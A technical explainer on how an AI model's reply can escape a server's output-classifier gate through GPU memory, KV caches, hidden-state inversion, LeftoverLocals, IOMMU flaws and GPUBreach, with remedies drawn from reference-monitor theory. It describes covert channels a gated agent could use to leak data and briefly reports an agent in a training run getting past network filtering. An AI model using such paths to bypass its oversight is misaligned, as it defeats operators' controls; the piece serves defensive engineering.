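# How AI model output can leave a server without passing its output gate, and what would close those paths

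## What an output gate does, and where a reply exists outside it

An output gate is software that inspects an AI model's reply and either releases it to the user or withholds it. Companies that offer large language models over the internet use gates to hold back replies such as instructions for making weapons. A gate usually contains a classifier, a second model that scores text as acceptable or unacceptable.

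The gate inspects one copy of the reply. Other copies exist at the same time in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that computed the reply, in the server's main memory, on the links between devices, and often in logs. Anyone who can read one of these copies has the reply, even if the gate blocks it. A customer who can only send requests over the internet can normally read only what the gate releases, but an administrator of the server can reach nearly everything.

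### When a gate decides

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the operator has to choose when to check it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a freely downloadable output classifier, describes three options. If the server shows the reply to the user as it is written and checks it only at the end, the harmful part may already be on the screen. If the server holds the whole reply in a buffer until it has been checked, the user has to wait. The third option is to score the reply as it grows and stop the model once the score crosses a limit. This is harder to do well because the beginning of a reply is often ambiguous. In addition, nearly all harmful replies in the usual training datasets are harmful from the first token, so a classifier can perform well on them by judging only the question.

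*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured how often such a streaming gate stops a reply too late. The researchers took the attacks that their output classifier had blocked, cut each reply at the token where the score first crossed the limit, and had another language model judge whether the text up to that point was harmful. It was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts to talk the model out of its rules. This is a good result, but it comes from one system, relies on a model as the judge, and leaves out replies that the classifier never blocked.

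The timing of the check also affects how much of a reply can end up in copies the gate never inspects. With a buffer, the complete reply exists inside the server before the gate decides whether to release it. A streaming gate can stop the model early, so that the rest of the reply is never generated.

### The path of a 1,000-token reply

A 1,000-token reply in English is roughly 4,000 characters, or 4 KB, which fits into a single page of a server's memory. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces the path of a request through vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, as its code stood in August 2025. The sizes below are calculated for Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, with 16-bit numbers.

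For every new token, the model's layers compute a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state (also called activations). The GPU uses the last layer's hidden state to compute the logits, one score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, and a sampler picks one token according to these scores. Each layer also stores two more lists of numbers for the token, a key and a value, in the KV cache so that later steps do not have to recompute them. vLLM divides this cache into blocks of 16 tokens, and each block takes 64 KB per layer by Gordic's formula. With 32 layers, the cache for the whole reply takes up about 130 MB, roughly 30,000 times the size of the text.

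The chosen token's number then moves from the GPU to the server's main memory. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* lists the processes that handle it there. Each GPU has a worker process, an engine core process schedules the work, and an API server process communicates with customers, so a machine with four GPUs runs six processes. The engine core adds the token's number to its record of the request and sends it through a socket to the API server, and software converts the numbers into text. An operator who wants a gate will usually put it around this point. Once the text passes the gate, the API server wraps it in a response, software encrypts the response, and the network card sends it out.

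In larger installations, a reply may leave the machine that generated it before it reaches the gate. Gordic describes a setup with two servers of eight GPUs each, where only one server runs the API process. The engines on the other server send their results over the network, so unchecked output passes through two network cards and a cable on its way to the gate.

Blocking a reply at the gate doesn't erase the copies that already exist. When a request ends, vLLM returns its KV-cache blocks to a pool of free blocks, and the cached contents of each block stay usable until vLLM assigns it to another request. If the gate's classifier is itself a language model, it adds another copy, because it has to load the reply into its own GPU memory to score it.

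| Copy of the reply | Where it sits | Size for 1,000 tokens | When it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the last layer | GPU memory | 8 KB per token | Before the decision, until the GPU reuses the memory |
| Logits | GPU memory | about 256 KB per token | Before the decision, until the GPU reuses the memory |
| KV cache | GPU memory, sometimes main memory or storage | about 130 MB | Before the decision and often after it |
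| Token numbers | GPU memory, the link to the processor, main memory, sockets | 4 KB | Before the decision |
| Text | Memory of the API server and of the gate | 4 KB | Before and during the decision |
| The classifier's own working data | GPU or main memory | depends on the classifier | During the decision |
| Logs, traces and crash dumps | Disks, monitoring services | 4 KB upwards | Beside the decision, possibly for months |

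### Equivalent plaintext

Every entry in this table is equivalent plaintext, meaning data from which somebody can recover the reply without the gate's approval. Text can be read directly, and token numbers can be converted to text with a lookup table. Logits are enough to identify the chosen token if the sampler always takes the highest score. If the sampler picks with some randomness, the logits show only which token the model favoured, but data from the next step can identify the one chosen.

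For hidden states the claim is less obvious, because a neural network squeezes and mixes its inputs and might lose information on the way. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the usual kind of language model almost never does. Write r(s; θ) for the hidden state at the last position when a model with weights θ reads the text s. Their theorem is that, with probability one over the random starting weights,

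s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ).

The proof relies on the model being built from smooth functions. The difference between two hidden states is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights where the two states differ. They then show that ordinary training never moves the weights into the exceptional set. The proof covers exact real numbers, but computers round, so the researchers also made about 5 billion comparisons between the states of 100,000 texts and found no collisions. They also found none after rounding the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits.

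They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, an old, small model. This took 28 seconds on average and required the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. Recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they had no efficient method for it. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) tested much longer prompts, of up to 4,112 tokens, and recovered them closely but not exactly. For a medical prompt of that length, taken from a middle layer of Llama-3, the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) gives a token-matching F1 score of 86.88 out of 100. The errors may not matter much to a thief. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), Słowikowski and Majewski found that their failures with GPT-2 were mostly on common function words, while content words were recovered almost perfectly.

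The KV cache is a more practical target, since servers keep it on purpose. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) reconstructed users' input from the cache and the model's weights. They report that operators almost always process, move and store the cache unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of it would slow the service too much. Their remedy, KV-Cloak, scrambles the cache with secret matrices and usually adds less than 1% to the delay. It does not protect the other items in the table.

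These experiments all recovered prompts. The result should also apply to replies, because a model processes every token of its reply except the last as input when generating the next one.

### The hardware around the reply

PCIe is the standard link between a server's processor and its GPUs, network cards and storage. Token numbers cross it in readable form unless both ends encrypt the traffic, as they do in NVIDIA's confidential computing mode.

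Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read or write main memory without the processor handling each transfer. GPUs and network cards depend on it for speed. A faulty or hostile device could use the same ability to read the API server's memory, and neither the gate nor any other program on the processor would have to run.

The IOMMU is the hardware unit that limits which memory addresses each device may reach by DMA. The operating system fills in the list of allowed addresses. The protection depends on what that list permits, and there is none unless the unit is switched on.

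A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host's own software. An administrator who copies this memory gets scrambled data. This design is meant to shrink the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. It removes the cloud company's software from that base but still relies on the processor. Luo and colleagues point out that fast confidential services deliberately move the KV cache outside the protected area to improve performance, so the cloud company holds the cache without having to break the protection.

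Attestation is a signed report that proves which hardware produced it and what firmware and settings that hardware runs. A customer can compare the report with expected values before sending any secrets. If the approved firmware has a flaw, the report will still match.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a separate, always-on computer inside a server, which administrators use to restart, repair or reinstall the machine remotely. It has its own processor, its own software and usually its own network connection. Because the gate is part of the server's software, someone who controls the BMC can typically replace it by starting the server with different software.

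### The requirement from the 1970s

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and no system on the market could keep a determined user away from other people's data. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a *reference monitor* as the core of a solution. It checks every reference that a running program makes to data, to other programs or to devices against what the user in question may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

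1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. The system must always invoke it, and this applies to the operating system as much as to users' programs.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it and satisfy themselves that it is correct.

The third condition came from experience. Operating systems of the time had more than 100,000 instructions, most of which ran with unlimited access to memory, and Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate anything that large. He also mentions successful break-ins on systems where security had been an afterthought.

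Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who gives data to a service program that somebody else wrote and wants to be sure the program passes it to nobody else. The program could leak the data by writing a file that the program's owner collects later, sending the owner a message, or encoding information in the bill. It could also signal to another program by opening and closing files in a pattern, or by varying its load on the machine so that the other program detects the slowdown. Lampson sorts these into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were not intended for communication. He doubts that there is a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

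In a model server, the language model takes the place of the service program, and the reply is its legitimate channel. Gordic notes that the API server attaches usage figures to each response, along with the reason the model stopped and, if the customer asks for them, the log probabilities of tokens. The usage figures serve as a bill. If a gate withholds a text but the bill still shows its length, and lengths range from 1 to 1,000 tokens, the bill reveals at most about 10 bits, in line with Lampson's guess of "a few bits or tens of bits" for a well-designed bill. The log probabilities reveal more because they are labelled with the tokens, so a gate that blocked the text but let that field through would release the reply.

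In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder define confinement as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release them. They also gave the second of Anderson's conditions the name it still has, *complete mediation*, which requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. They extended this requirement beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which is when crash dumps and management controllers are used.

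A gate that runs as an ordinary process fails all three of Anderson's conditions. The serving software calls it when a text is ready for release, but nothing calls it when a device reads memory by DMA, when an administrator takes a snapshot of a process or when the engine writes the KV cache to storage. It is not tamper-proof, since the operating system loads it and can change or stop it. It is also not small enough to verify, since the classifier is a neural network that nobody knows how to prove correct, and it runs on top of an operating system and GPU drivers far larger than anything Anderson was looking at. Engineers can partly fix this last failure by putting the release decision into a small separate program that sends nothing out without a positive verdict, and verifying that program. The classifier will still make mistakes, but nobody will get around its verdict as long as there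 is complete mediation, meaning that every path out of the machine goes through the small program.

A better classifier does nothing for any of this. Let p be the probability that the gate wrongly releases a harmful reply, and q the probability that somebody obtains the same reply by another path. If the two are independent, the probability that the reply gets out is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

With invented figures of 1% for p and 5% for q, this comes to 5.95%. A perfect classifier would only bring it down to 5%. When q is close to zero, the result depends almost entirely on the classifier, but whether q is close to zero depends on who the attacker is.

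### Five attacker positions

An ordinary API user sends requests over the internet and gets back what the server returns. He has no account on the machine and no device in it, so he normally can't reach any of the copies in the table. This is a strong argument for a software gate. A company that worries mainly about customers misusing its model has put its check in the right place and should focus on improving its classifiers.

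The one known exception concerns other users' prompts. Servers reuse the KV cache when two requests contain the same text, so the later request gets its answer faster. *CachePrune* (2026) describes attacks in which a normal client uses this time difference to test guesses about another user's prompt and gradually reconstructs it. Luo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because the server reuses the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker would have to guess 16 tokens at once, out of some 10^80 combinations. But this count treats every combination as equally likely, and an attacker who knows the standard form that a victim is filling in has far less to guess. The obvious remedy is to share the cache only within one user's session, which *CachePrune* rejects as too slow and too memory-intensive. As a compromise, vLLM lets the operator mix a secret value into the cache's index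 so that only requests with the same value share entries.

A co-tenant runs his own programs on the same hardware, as cloud customers often do. He may find data that another program left in the GPU, as in the LeftoverLocals leak, or he may use a side channel, an unintended signal such as timing or power use that reveals information about a computation. *LLMs in Cloud* reports a 2025 side-channel experiment on locally run models, in which the attacker inferred tokens from patterns of processor cache use, and their positions from timing, without special privileges on the victim's system. A company that rents each server to only one customer at a time removes most of the opportunity for these attacks.

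Compromised host software or a malicious administrator can read the serving process's memory, switch on logging, trigger a crash dump or turn the gate off. An attacker with this access doesn't need subtle methods. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* makes the same point about military systems, where a malicious user with a high clearance can compromise secret data without a covert channel. CVMs and attestation exist mainly to protect against attackers with this kind of access, which a software gate alone cannot do.

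A person with physical access can attach equipment to memory modules or links, swap a device or take a disk. Memory encryption makes this harder, though how much depends on the design. Locks, cameras and tamper detection have to protect against what encryption doesn't prevent.

The last position is the gated workload itself, meaning the model and any code it runs. As in Lampson's problem, the sender is inside and can use a covert channel, which is a side channel used deliberately to pass data to a receiver. Verification is of limited help because, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, such channels are typically a side effect of trusted software that is working properly. Lampson's fallback was to limit their capacity, but a short reply is hard to protect this way. A 4 KB reply is 32,000 bits, so a channel of one bit per second would leak all of it in about nine hours.

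A model that only writes text has few ways to use any such channel, because it affects only which tokens come out, how many, and a little of the timing. The risk becomes serious when the model works as an agent, running programs and calling other services before it writes a final answer. Each of those calls can carry data out, and a gate that inspects only the final answer doesn't check them. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in one of its training runs got past network filtering.

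## GPU local memory: the LeftoverLocals leak

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that a program on a shared GPU could read numbers that another user's program had just left in a part of the chip called local memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf used this to capture the hidden state of a language model's last layer, which is small and exists only briefly. They turned it back into text and could follow the other user's conversation with the model. Their program never accessed the original text, the token numbers or the server's main memory, so an output gate would not have stopped it. The public catalogue of security flaws lists the leak as CVE-2023-4969.

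### How data stays behind

A GPU contains many compute units, each a group of simple processors that work in parallel. The units share the GPU's large main memory, called global memory, which holds the model's weights and the KV cache. Each unit also has its own local memory (NVIDIA calls it "shared memory"), which is much faster and typically holds between 16 and 64 KB. Programmers use it for numbers that a calculation needs repeatedly, because fetching them from global memory each time would be slow.

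Programs that run on a GPU are called kernels, and they usually run for a very short time. A language model launches at least one for every layer. The GPU normally finishes one kernel before it starts the next, even if the two belong to different users, and the next kernel gets the same local memory. The affected GPUs did not erase this memory between kernels, so a kernel that read it before writing to it would get the previous kernel's numbers.

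Operating systems have long erased main memory before giving it to another program, but on GPUs it was less clear who was responsible for this. Reading memory that a GPU kernel hasn't written to is "undefined behaviour", which means a correct program never does it and the hardware may return anything. However, the specification of Vulkan, a widely used programming framework for GPUs, requires that a GPU not break the operating system's guarantees about which processes can see each other's memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf argue that several platforms clearly violated this requirement. Microsoft, however, told CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, that the behaviour was "by design".

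### From the last layer to the reply

The last step of a language model is a single multiplication. Write h for the hidden state that enters the output layer and W for that layer's table of weights. The logits z are

z = W h.

Anyone who has both W and h can repeat this calculation. In the 7-billion-parameter model that Sorensen and Khlaaf attacked, h has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so each output token takes about 131 million multiplications. An ordinary computer does that in a fraction of a second. If the sampler always picks the token with the highest score, the result is the token the model wrote.

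This is a lot easier than recovering prompts, as Nikolaou and colleagues did, because the observer works forwards through the model and has only one step left.

The model's weights are too large to collect through local memory, but if the victim is using a model that anyone can download, the observer only has to identify it. About 80 MB of weight fragments pass through local memory in one pass through the model's layers, and Sorensen and Khlaaf consider this enough to identify a public model. They assumed this step in their demonstration and did not test it against a large collection of similar models.

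That leaves h, which has to fit into the local memory of one compute unit. Sorensen and Khlaaf give its size as 4 KB. They may mean 4,096 numbers rather than 4,096 bytes. That many numbers would take up 8 KB at 16 bits each or 16 KB at 32 bits. At any of these sizes, h fits easily into 64 KB.

The graphics card in the demonstration was an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT with 84 compute units:

84 × 65,536 bytes = 5,505,024 bytes, or about 5.5 MB.

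The observer could read 5.5 MB each time he launched a kernel. The victim's model had 33 layers, and 33 × 5.5 MB comes to the 181 MB that Sorensen and Khlaaf report for each query. But this calculation covers only one pass through the layers, and a model makes a pass for every token, so a 1,000-token reply would expose up to 181 GB if the observer caught everything. To reconstruct the reply, he needs only the 1,000 final hidden states, which take up at most 16 MB in total.

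### What the attack requires

The observer, a co-tenant in the previous section's terms, needs to run ordinary GPU programs on the same machine at the same time as the victim, but doesn't need administrator rights. The leak also worked between Docker containers, which operators often use to separate different users' programs. The machine keeps no record of such reads, and the victim would notice almost no slowdown. Sorensen and Khlaaf think an amateur programmer could manage at least the data collection.

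The stolen text contained mistakes. Some tokens appeared twice or went missing, depending on when the GPU scheduled the observer's kernel, and others were replaced by related words, such as "Facebook" where the model had named another company. Sorensen and Khlaaf judge the text more than accurate enough for a reader to understand the reply, but they support this with an example and give no error rate.

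A bigger reservation is that they changed the victim's software, llama.cpp, a popular open-source tool for running language models. Its own code for the last multiplication did not keep h in local memory in a convenient form, so they replaced that code with a version that follows the usual advice for fast GPU code. They say a more complicated attack would have worked without this change, which is plausible, but they didn't carry it out.

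The victim was also having a single conversation, and the attack would probably be harder on a commercial server. These servers usually process many customers' requests together, so the last step multiplies W by a whole table of hidden states. GPUs do this in small tiles, and local memory holds only some of the tiles at any moment.

Sorensen and Khlaaf present the leak as a threat to the victim's privacy. The threat to an output gate is somewhat different because the observer and the customer may be the same person. That person could request something forbidden through the normal interface and use their own program on the same GPU to read the answer that the gate withholds. Only a streaming gate, which checks the reply as it is generated, would limit the damage, because every token of a finished reply has already passed through local memory.

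A company that keeps its weights secret is better protected because an outsider who obtains h still lacks W. Secrecy doesn't help against an insider who has a copy of the weights, after a theft, or if the program running the model cooperates with the observer. Sorensen and Khlaaf showed in a video that two programs can use leftover local memory as a covert channel, and one 5.5 MB reading can hold more than a thousand 4 KB replies.

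### Which GPUs leaked

Sorensen and Khlaaf tested 11 devices from seven makers and reported the problem in September 2023, four months before they published it. The table combines their results with what the makers told them and CERT/CC.

| Maker | Affected? | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | Optional driver setting, from May 2024 |
| Apple | Yes, including the MacBook Air with M2 chip | Built into the M3 and A17 chips; at least one older iPad appeared to have a patch |
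| Qualcomm | Yes | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Some devices, according to Google | Driver release of December 2023 |
| NVIDIA | No, by its own account; the tests found only zeros | None needed |
| Arm | No, by its own account; the tests found other data, which Arm traced to the same process | None needed |
| Intel | The tests found only zeros, and CERT/CC lists it as unaffected | None needed |

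Most GPUs in AI servers were probably never exposed to this leak, because NVIDIA makes most of them and Sorensen and Khlaaf found no leak on its cards. They suspect the reason is that NVIDIA may have learned from similar leaks that Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani found on its GPUs in *CUDA Leaks* (2013). In one test, those researchers obtained 64 KB of another program's data.

The AMD devices tested were consumer products. But AMD's bulletin on the flaw, *GPU Memory Leaks*, also lists fixes for its Instinct accelerators, including the MI300X, which AMD built for data centres.

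### Clearing the memory

The direct remedy is to overwrite local memory with zeros after each kernel. A GPU programmer can add instructions to do this at the end of the kernel, before anybody else's kernel can start. This is awkward in practice because the code that uses local memory is often deep inside a library that somebody else wrote and optimised. The compiler may also delete the added instructions because the program never uses the zeros.

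It is better for the driver or the hardware to clear local memory, because this covers every program. The clearing has to happen in one uninterrupted step with the kernel it cleans up after. When Sorensen and Khlaaf examined one open-source driver for AMD cards, its clearing was always invoked, in Anderson's terms, but it ran as a separate kernel. An observer's kernel could get into the queue between the program's kernel and the clearing kernel, and read everything before the driver erased it.

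AMD's fix is a new operating mode that stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears the memory between processes. It is off by default, so an administrator has to turn it on. AMD expects it to slow the GPU mainly when several processes would otherwise run at once, and expects clearing the memory to slow it less. An operator who runs one model on each GPU should therefore see little slowdown. If the gate's classifier runs as a second process on the same GPU, the classifier and the model won't be able to run at the same time.

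The Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation* describes how the driver lets only one process use the GPU at a time and runs a small cleaning program between jobs. That program erases local memory and the registers, the even smaller stores that hold the numbers a processor is working on. A later change to the driver, König's *drm/amdgpu*, reduced the overhead by running the cleaning program only for the first job from each client instead of every job. These measures separate programs but not customers whose requests go through the same serving program, though those customers can't run GPU code there anyway.

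The fixes arrived slowly. AMD released the fix for virtual machines on the MI300X in May 2024, but the equivalent for the older MI210 came only in June 2025, 21 months after the first report. When AMD last revised its bulletin, in July 2025, it still planned to release Windows drivers for several consumer cards in October. As of July 2024, Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) listed the firmware package as vulnerable in seven Ubuntu releases, with the fix deferred. Operators of AMD cards should check that the protection setting is on, even if their drivers are current.

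Clearing local memory also doesn't protect data stored elsewhere on the GPU. The KV cache and the logits are in global memory, where page tables isolate each program's memory from the others. The GPUBreach attack in the next section works by corrupting those tables.

### Similar leaks since 2024

GPU registers can leak data much as local memory does. *Whispering Pixels* (2024) described leaks that occur when a program reads registers before writing to them, and AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* recommends the same optional mode to mitigate them.

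The most relevant case for AI servers is from 2026. AMD (2026) reported in May that its GPU firmware did not properly clean up shared registers, so an attacker in one virtual machine could potentially reach data belonging to another. The attacker needs administrator rights only inside his own virtual machine, and cloud customers normally have them. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0427* (2026), a copy of the public record, lists the MI210, MI300X and MI325X as affected and gives the severity as 4.6 out of 10. An update to AMD's host driver fixes the flaw. The record doesn't describe an attack on a language model, and it is unclear how much useful data an attacker could get from the registers.

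Two other cases concern phones and personal computers. Imagination Technologies' *GPU Register value contents leaked from secure workloads to non-secure world* (2026) covers a leak from protected programs to ordinary ones, which the company has fixed in its driver kit. MITRE's *CVE-2026-49269* (2026) describes a demonstration on Apple's M1 chip in which one app recovered a 128-bit secret from another through the registers. The record is labeled "disputed". Apple says that only older hardware is affected and that its current chips already prevent the leak, but M1 computers still in use may remain exposed.

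### Keeping tenants on separate GPUs

The simplest remedy is not to share a GPU between tenants, which works against LeftoverLocals on any card and driver version. This leaves capacity unused, because a tenant with a small model gets a whole GPU. The operator also has to clear the card before the next tenant receives it, a step that NVIDIA's confidential computing mode includes. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought it unlikely that large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft shared GPUs in the vulnerable way, but found too little public documentation to be sure.

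A cheaper option is to divide one GPU into parts. NVIDIA's version, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), gives each tenant separate compute units and a share of the memory. This should stop tenants from reading each other's leftover local memory, but it isolates them less well than a second card would. *PAGE404* (2026), a paper about an attack on GPU isolation, cites an earlier attack, MIGraine, that leaked information between MIG instances through page faults, the interruptions that occur when a program needs data not currently in memory.

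Tenants on separate GPUs still share the server's main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) shows that one tenant can detect another GPU's transfers because they delay his own. The delays give him clues about the kind of work the other tenant is doing, but they don't reveal the text. Two cooperating tenants can use the delays as a covert channel that carries 20 bits per second almost without errors. A 4 KB reply takes about 27 minutes at that speed, so the channel is usable if the sender already has the reply and can run his own code.

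The copies in main memory also remain after the GPU has finished. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested this on a consumer set-up with part of a 9-billion-parameter model running on the GPU. The researchers placed marked strings in the prompts and searched a snapshot of the computer's main memory. They recovered nine strings after the first request and all sixteen after two more. Erasing the data while the program ran removed much of it with little loss of speed, but some prompts were still recoverable.

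## Direct memory access: GPUBreach and the IOMMU that was never switched on

LeftoverLocals exposed data inside the GPU. A GPU can also use direct memory access (DMA) to reach the server's main memory and copy from it a reply that the gate is still checking or has already blocked.

The IOMMU is meant to prevent this, but two recent cases show how the protection can fail. On some motherboards, the firmware reported that DMA protection was active although it had never set up the IOMMU. In the GPUBreach attack, an ordinary GPU program took control of the host even though the IOMMU was on and working correctly.

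### How an IOMMU checks a request

When a program on the processor reads memory, the processor looks up the address in a page table, which translates it into a physical location. The operating system keeps a separate table for each program, and one program can't read another's data because its table has no entry for that data. But these tables don't apply to DMA requests, which a device sends to memory over PCIe.

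The IOMMU sits on this route and does for devices what page tables do for programs. Each request carries a number that identifies the device, and the IOMMU uses it to find that device's table, T. It then splits the requested address into a page of 4,096 bytes and a position within the page. If T has an entry for the page, and the entry permits the operation (reading or writing), the IOMMU computes

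physical address = 4,096 × T(page) + position

and lets the request through. For example, address 8,200 is position 8 in page 2. If the table assigns page 2 to physical page 500, the request goes to address 2,048,008. If the table has no entry for page 2, the IOMMU blocks the request and records a fault.

The device's driver, the part of the operating system that controls the device, determines what the table contains. Before a transfer, the driver calls the operating system to add the pages the device will need, and it should have them removed afterwards.

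An output gate can't block a DMA request, because the request doesn't call any software. The gate can't detect the access afterwards either, because reading a page leaves it unchanged. In Anderson's terms, the IOMMU is the reference monitor for devices, and the gate covers only replies that leave through the API.

The IOMMU checks addresses, not the data stored at them. It also works in whole pages, so if a small buffer shares a page with other data, the device can reach both. Since a 1,000-token reply fits into one page, a single wrong entry in the IOMMU's page table can expose it. Because the checks slow transfers somewhat, administrators sometimes run the IOMMU in a "pass-through" mode that lets devices reach all of main memory. A tool may then list the IOMMU as enabled even though it restricts nothing. Transfers between GPUs over NVLink bypass the IOMMU.

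Researchers knew well before GPUBreach that an IOMMU doesn't make a hostile device harmless. *Understanding the Security of Discrete GPUs* (Zhu and others, 2017) showed that malware on a graphics card could get around the IOMMU under certain circumstances, and that altered GPU microcode, the card's internal control software, could gain access to all of the host's memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack, *Thunderclap* (2019), in which researchers took control of a computer with its IOMMU on by attaching a custom-built device and exploiting weaknesses in the operating system. Locking the server room is a reasonable response to *Thunderclap* but doesn't help against GPUBreach, because there the hostile device is a GPU that the operator bought and installed.

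### Firmware that reported protection it had not set up

The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) describes the flaw numbered VU#382314. UEFI is the firmware that starts a computer and hands over to the operating system. On the affected boards, the firmware reported that DMA protection was active but failed to configure and enable the IOMMU during start-up. The flaw affects boards from ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI.

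An attacker needs physical access to the computer and a DMA-capable PCIe device, which must act in the short time before the operating system switches on its own protection. Gigabyte rates the severity as medium, at 6.8 out of 10. The need for physical access lowers the score, but Gigabyte rates the possible damage to both secrecy and integrity as high.

Memory normally holds no replies during this window, because the serving software hasn't started. But somebody who can change memory before the operating system loads can plant code that runs underneath it, and the CERT Coordination Center lists such code injection among the consequences. The planted code could later copy every reply or change the gate's verdicts, and switching on the IOMMU afterwards would not remove it.

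Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of Riot Games, a video-game company, found the flaw. Games companies have a reason to examine DMA because some players cheat with devices that use it to read a game's memory.

Most of the boards are for desktop computers and workstations. ASUS's list includes Intel's workstation chipsets W480, W680 and W790, and Gigabyte's includes AMD's TRX50, so a small company that runs a model on a workstation could own one. Supermicro, which makes many AI servers, reported that its firmware is not affected. But when the CERT Coordination Center last revised the notice, on 22 December 2025, it listed the status of 14 of the 24 vendors as unknown, including Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

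Firmware updates fix the flaw, and the affected makers had begun to release them by December, four months after they learned of it. ASUS also asks its customers to set "IOMMU DMA Protection" to "Enable with Full Protection" in the firmware's settings menu. A server may still be unprotected if its administrator installs the update but doesn't check this setting.

Firmware can therefore report that the IOMMU is on when it is off, and any tool that relied only on that report would have been wrong too. Attestation might also have missed the problem, because the machine could have had approved firmware and the right setting while the IOMMU was off. It is safer for an operator to have a test device request a forbidden address early in start-up, after each firmware update, and confirm that the IOMMU blocks it. Checking from within the operating system is easier, but by then the operating system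 has usually set up the IOMMU itself, so the check would miss the earlier gap.

### From a memory error to control of the host

GPUBreach relies on Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. These chips store each bit as a small electrical charge and arrange the bits in rows. If a program makes the chip open the same row many times in quick succession, charge leaks from neighbouring rows and can change a bit there, even if the program doesn't have permission to write to those rows.

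Researchers first reported Rowhammer in processors' main memory in 2014, but the first attack on an NVIDIA GPU, GPUHammer, came in 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPUHammer could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 80%. It damaged data but didn't let the attacker read any.

Lin and colleagues, who work at the University of Toronto, went much further with the same kind of error. Their attacker runs an ordinary program on the GPU, without special rights. The design of the system depends on four assumptions, which fail one after another:

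1. *Memory keeps what programs write to it.* Rowhammer changes bits in memory that the attacker has no right to change.
2. *Only the driver can change the GPU's page tables.* The GPU keeps these tables in its own memory, where such errors can occur. After a suitable error, the attacker's program could edit its own table and then read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other users' data.
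3. *Only trusted parts of the GPU write to the driver's buffers.* The GPU's internal controller sends messages to the driver through buffers in main memory, which the IOMMU has to leave open. With control of its page table, the attacker's program could write there too.
4. *Messages from the GPU are correct.* NVIDIA's driver used values from these buffers without checking them, in dozens of places. False values made the driver overwrite memory that the GPU itself couldn't reach, and this gave the attacker full administrator rights on the host.

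The IOMMU worked as designed, blocking the GPU from every page that wasn't on its list, but the attack went through a page that was on it. The driver has full access to the operating system's memory, so it could do the damage that the GPU couldn't do directly.

### What GPUBreach means for a gate

An attacker could bypass an output gate by reading the GPU's memory alone, because it holds plaintext equivalent to the output, such as the KV cache. Keeping the model's weights secret helps against LeftoverLocals but not here, because the weights are in the same memory. Lin and colleagues extracted some of them from a running language-model server.

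The researchers did not try to recover a reply. In their closest test, they targeted a secret key that stayed in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, and they recovered the whole key in 44 of 1,000 runs. A KV cache typically remains for seconds or longer, so it should be much easier to catch, although an attacker would still have to find the right blocks in about 47 GB of memory. The researchers' first scan of this memory took less than five minutes.

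The gate's classifier is also at risk if it runs on the same GPU. Lin and colleagues changed one instruction in NVIDIA's standard math library after the GPU had loaded it. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. Nobody has repeated this with a text classifier. A text classifier damaged this badly would block or release replies almost at random. An operator would probably notice, but some replies could get out before then.

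With administrator rights on the host, the attacker no longer needs any of this, because he can simply turn off the gate.

This also weakens a remedy from the previous section, giving each tenant a separate GPU. That stops LeftoverLocals, but tenants whose programs run in containers on the same server still share one operating system and one GPU driver. A tenant who takes over the driver through his own GPU controls the whole server. Virtual machines should be safer when each has its own GPU and its own copy of the driver, because the attacker would gain control only of a system he already administers. Lin and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

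### Which machines are at risk

The demonstration used one type of card with error correction turned off: the RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The attack also requires a feature, available in most setups, that lets the processor and GPU share memory addresses. It requires some knowledge of where the operating system keeps its data too, which the researchers assumed an attacker could get through a side channel.

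Large AI companies mostly use server GPUs with another type of memory, HBM. Hu, Brown and colleagues cite laboratory work that found Rowhammer errors in HBM2 chips, but nobody has demonstrated GPUBreach on a server GPU with HBM. GPUBreach is therefore mainly a problem for companies that run models on workstation cards, whether they own the cards or rent them in the cloud. Lin and colleagues leave open whether it works on a GPU divided with MIG or in NVIDIA's confidential computing mode.

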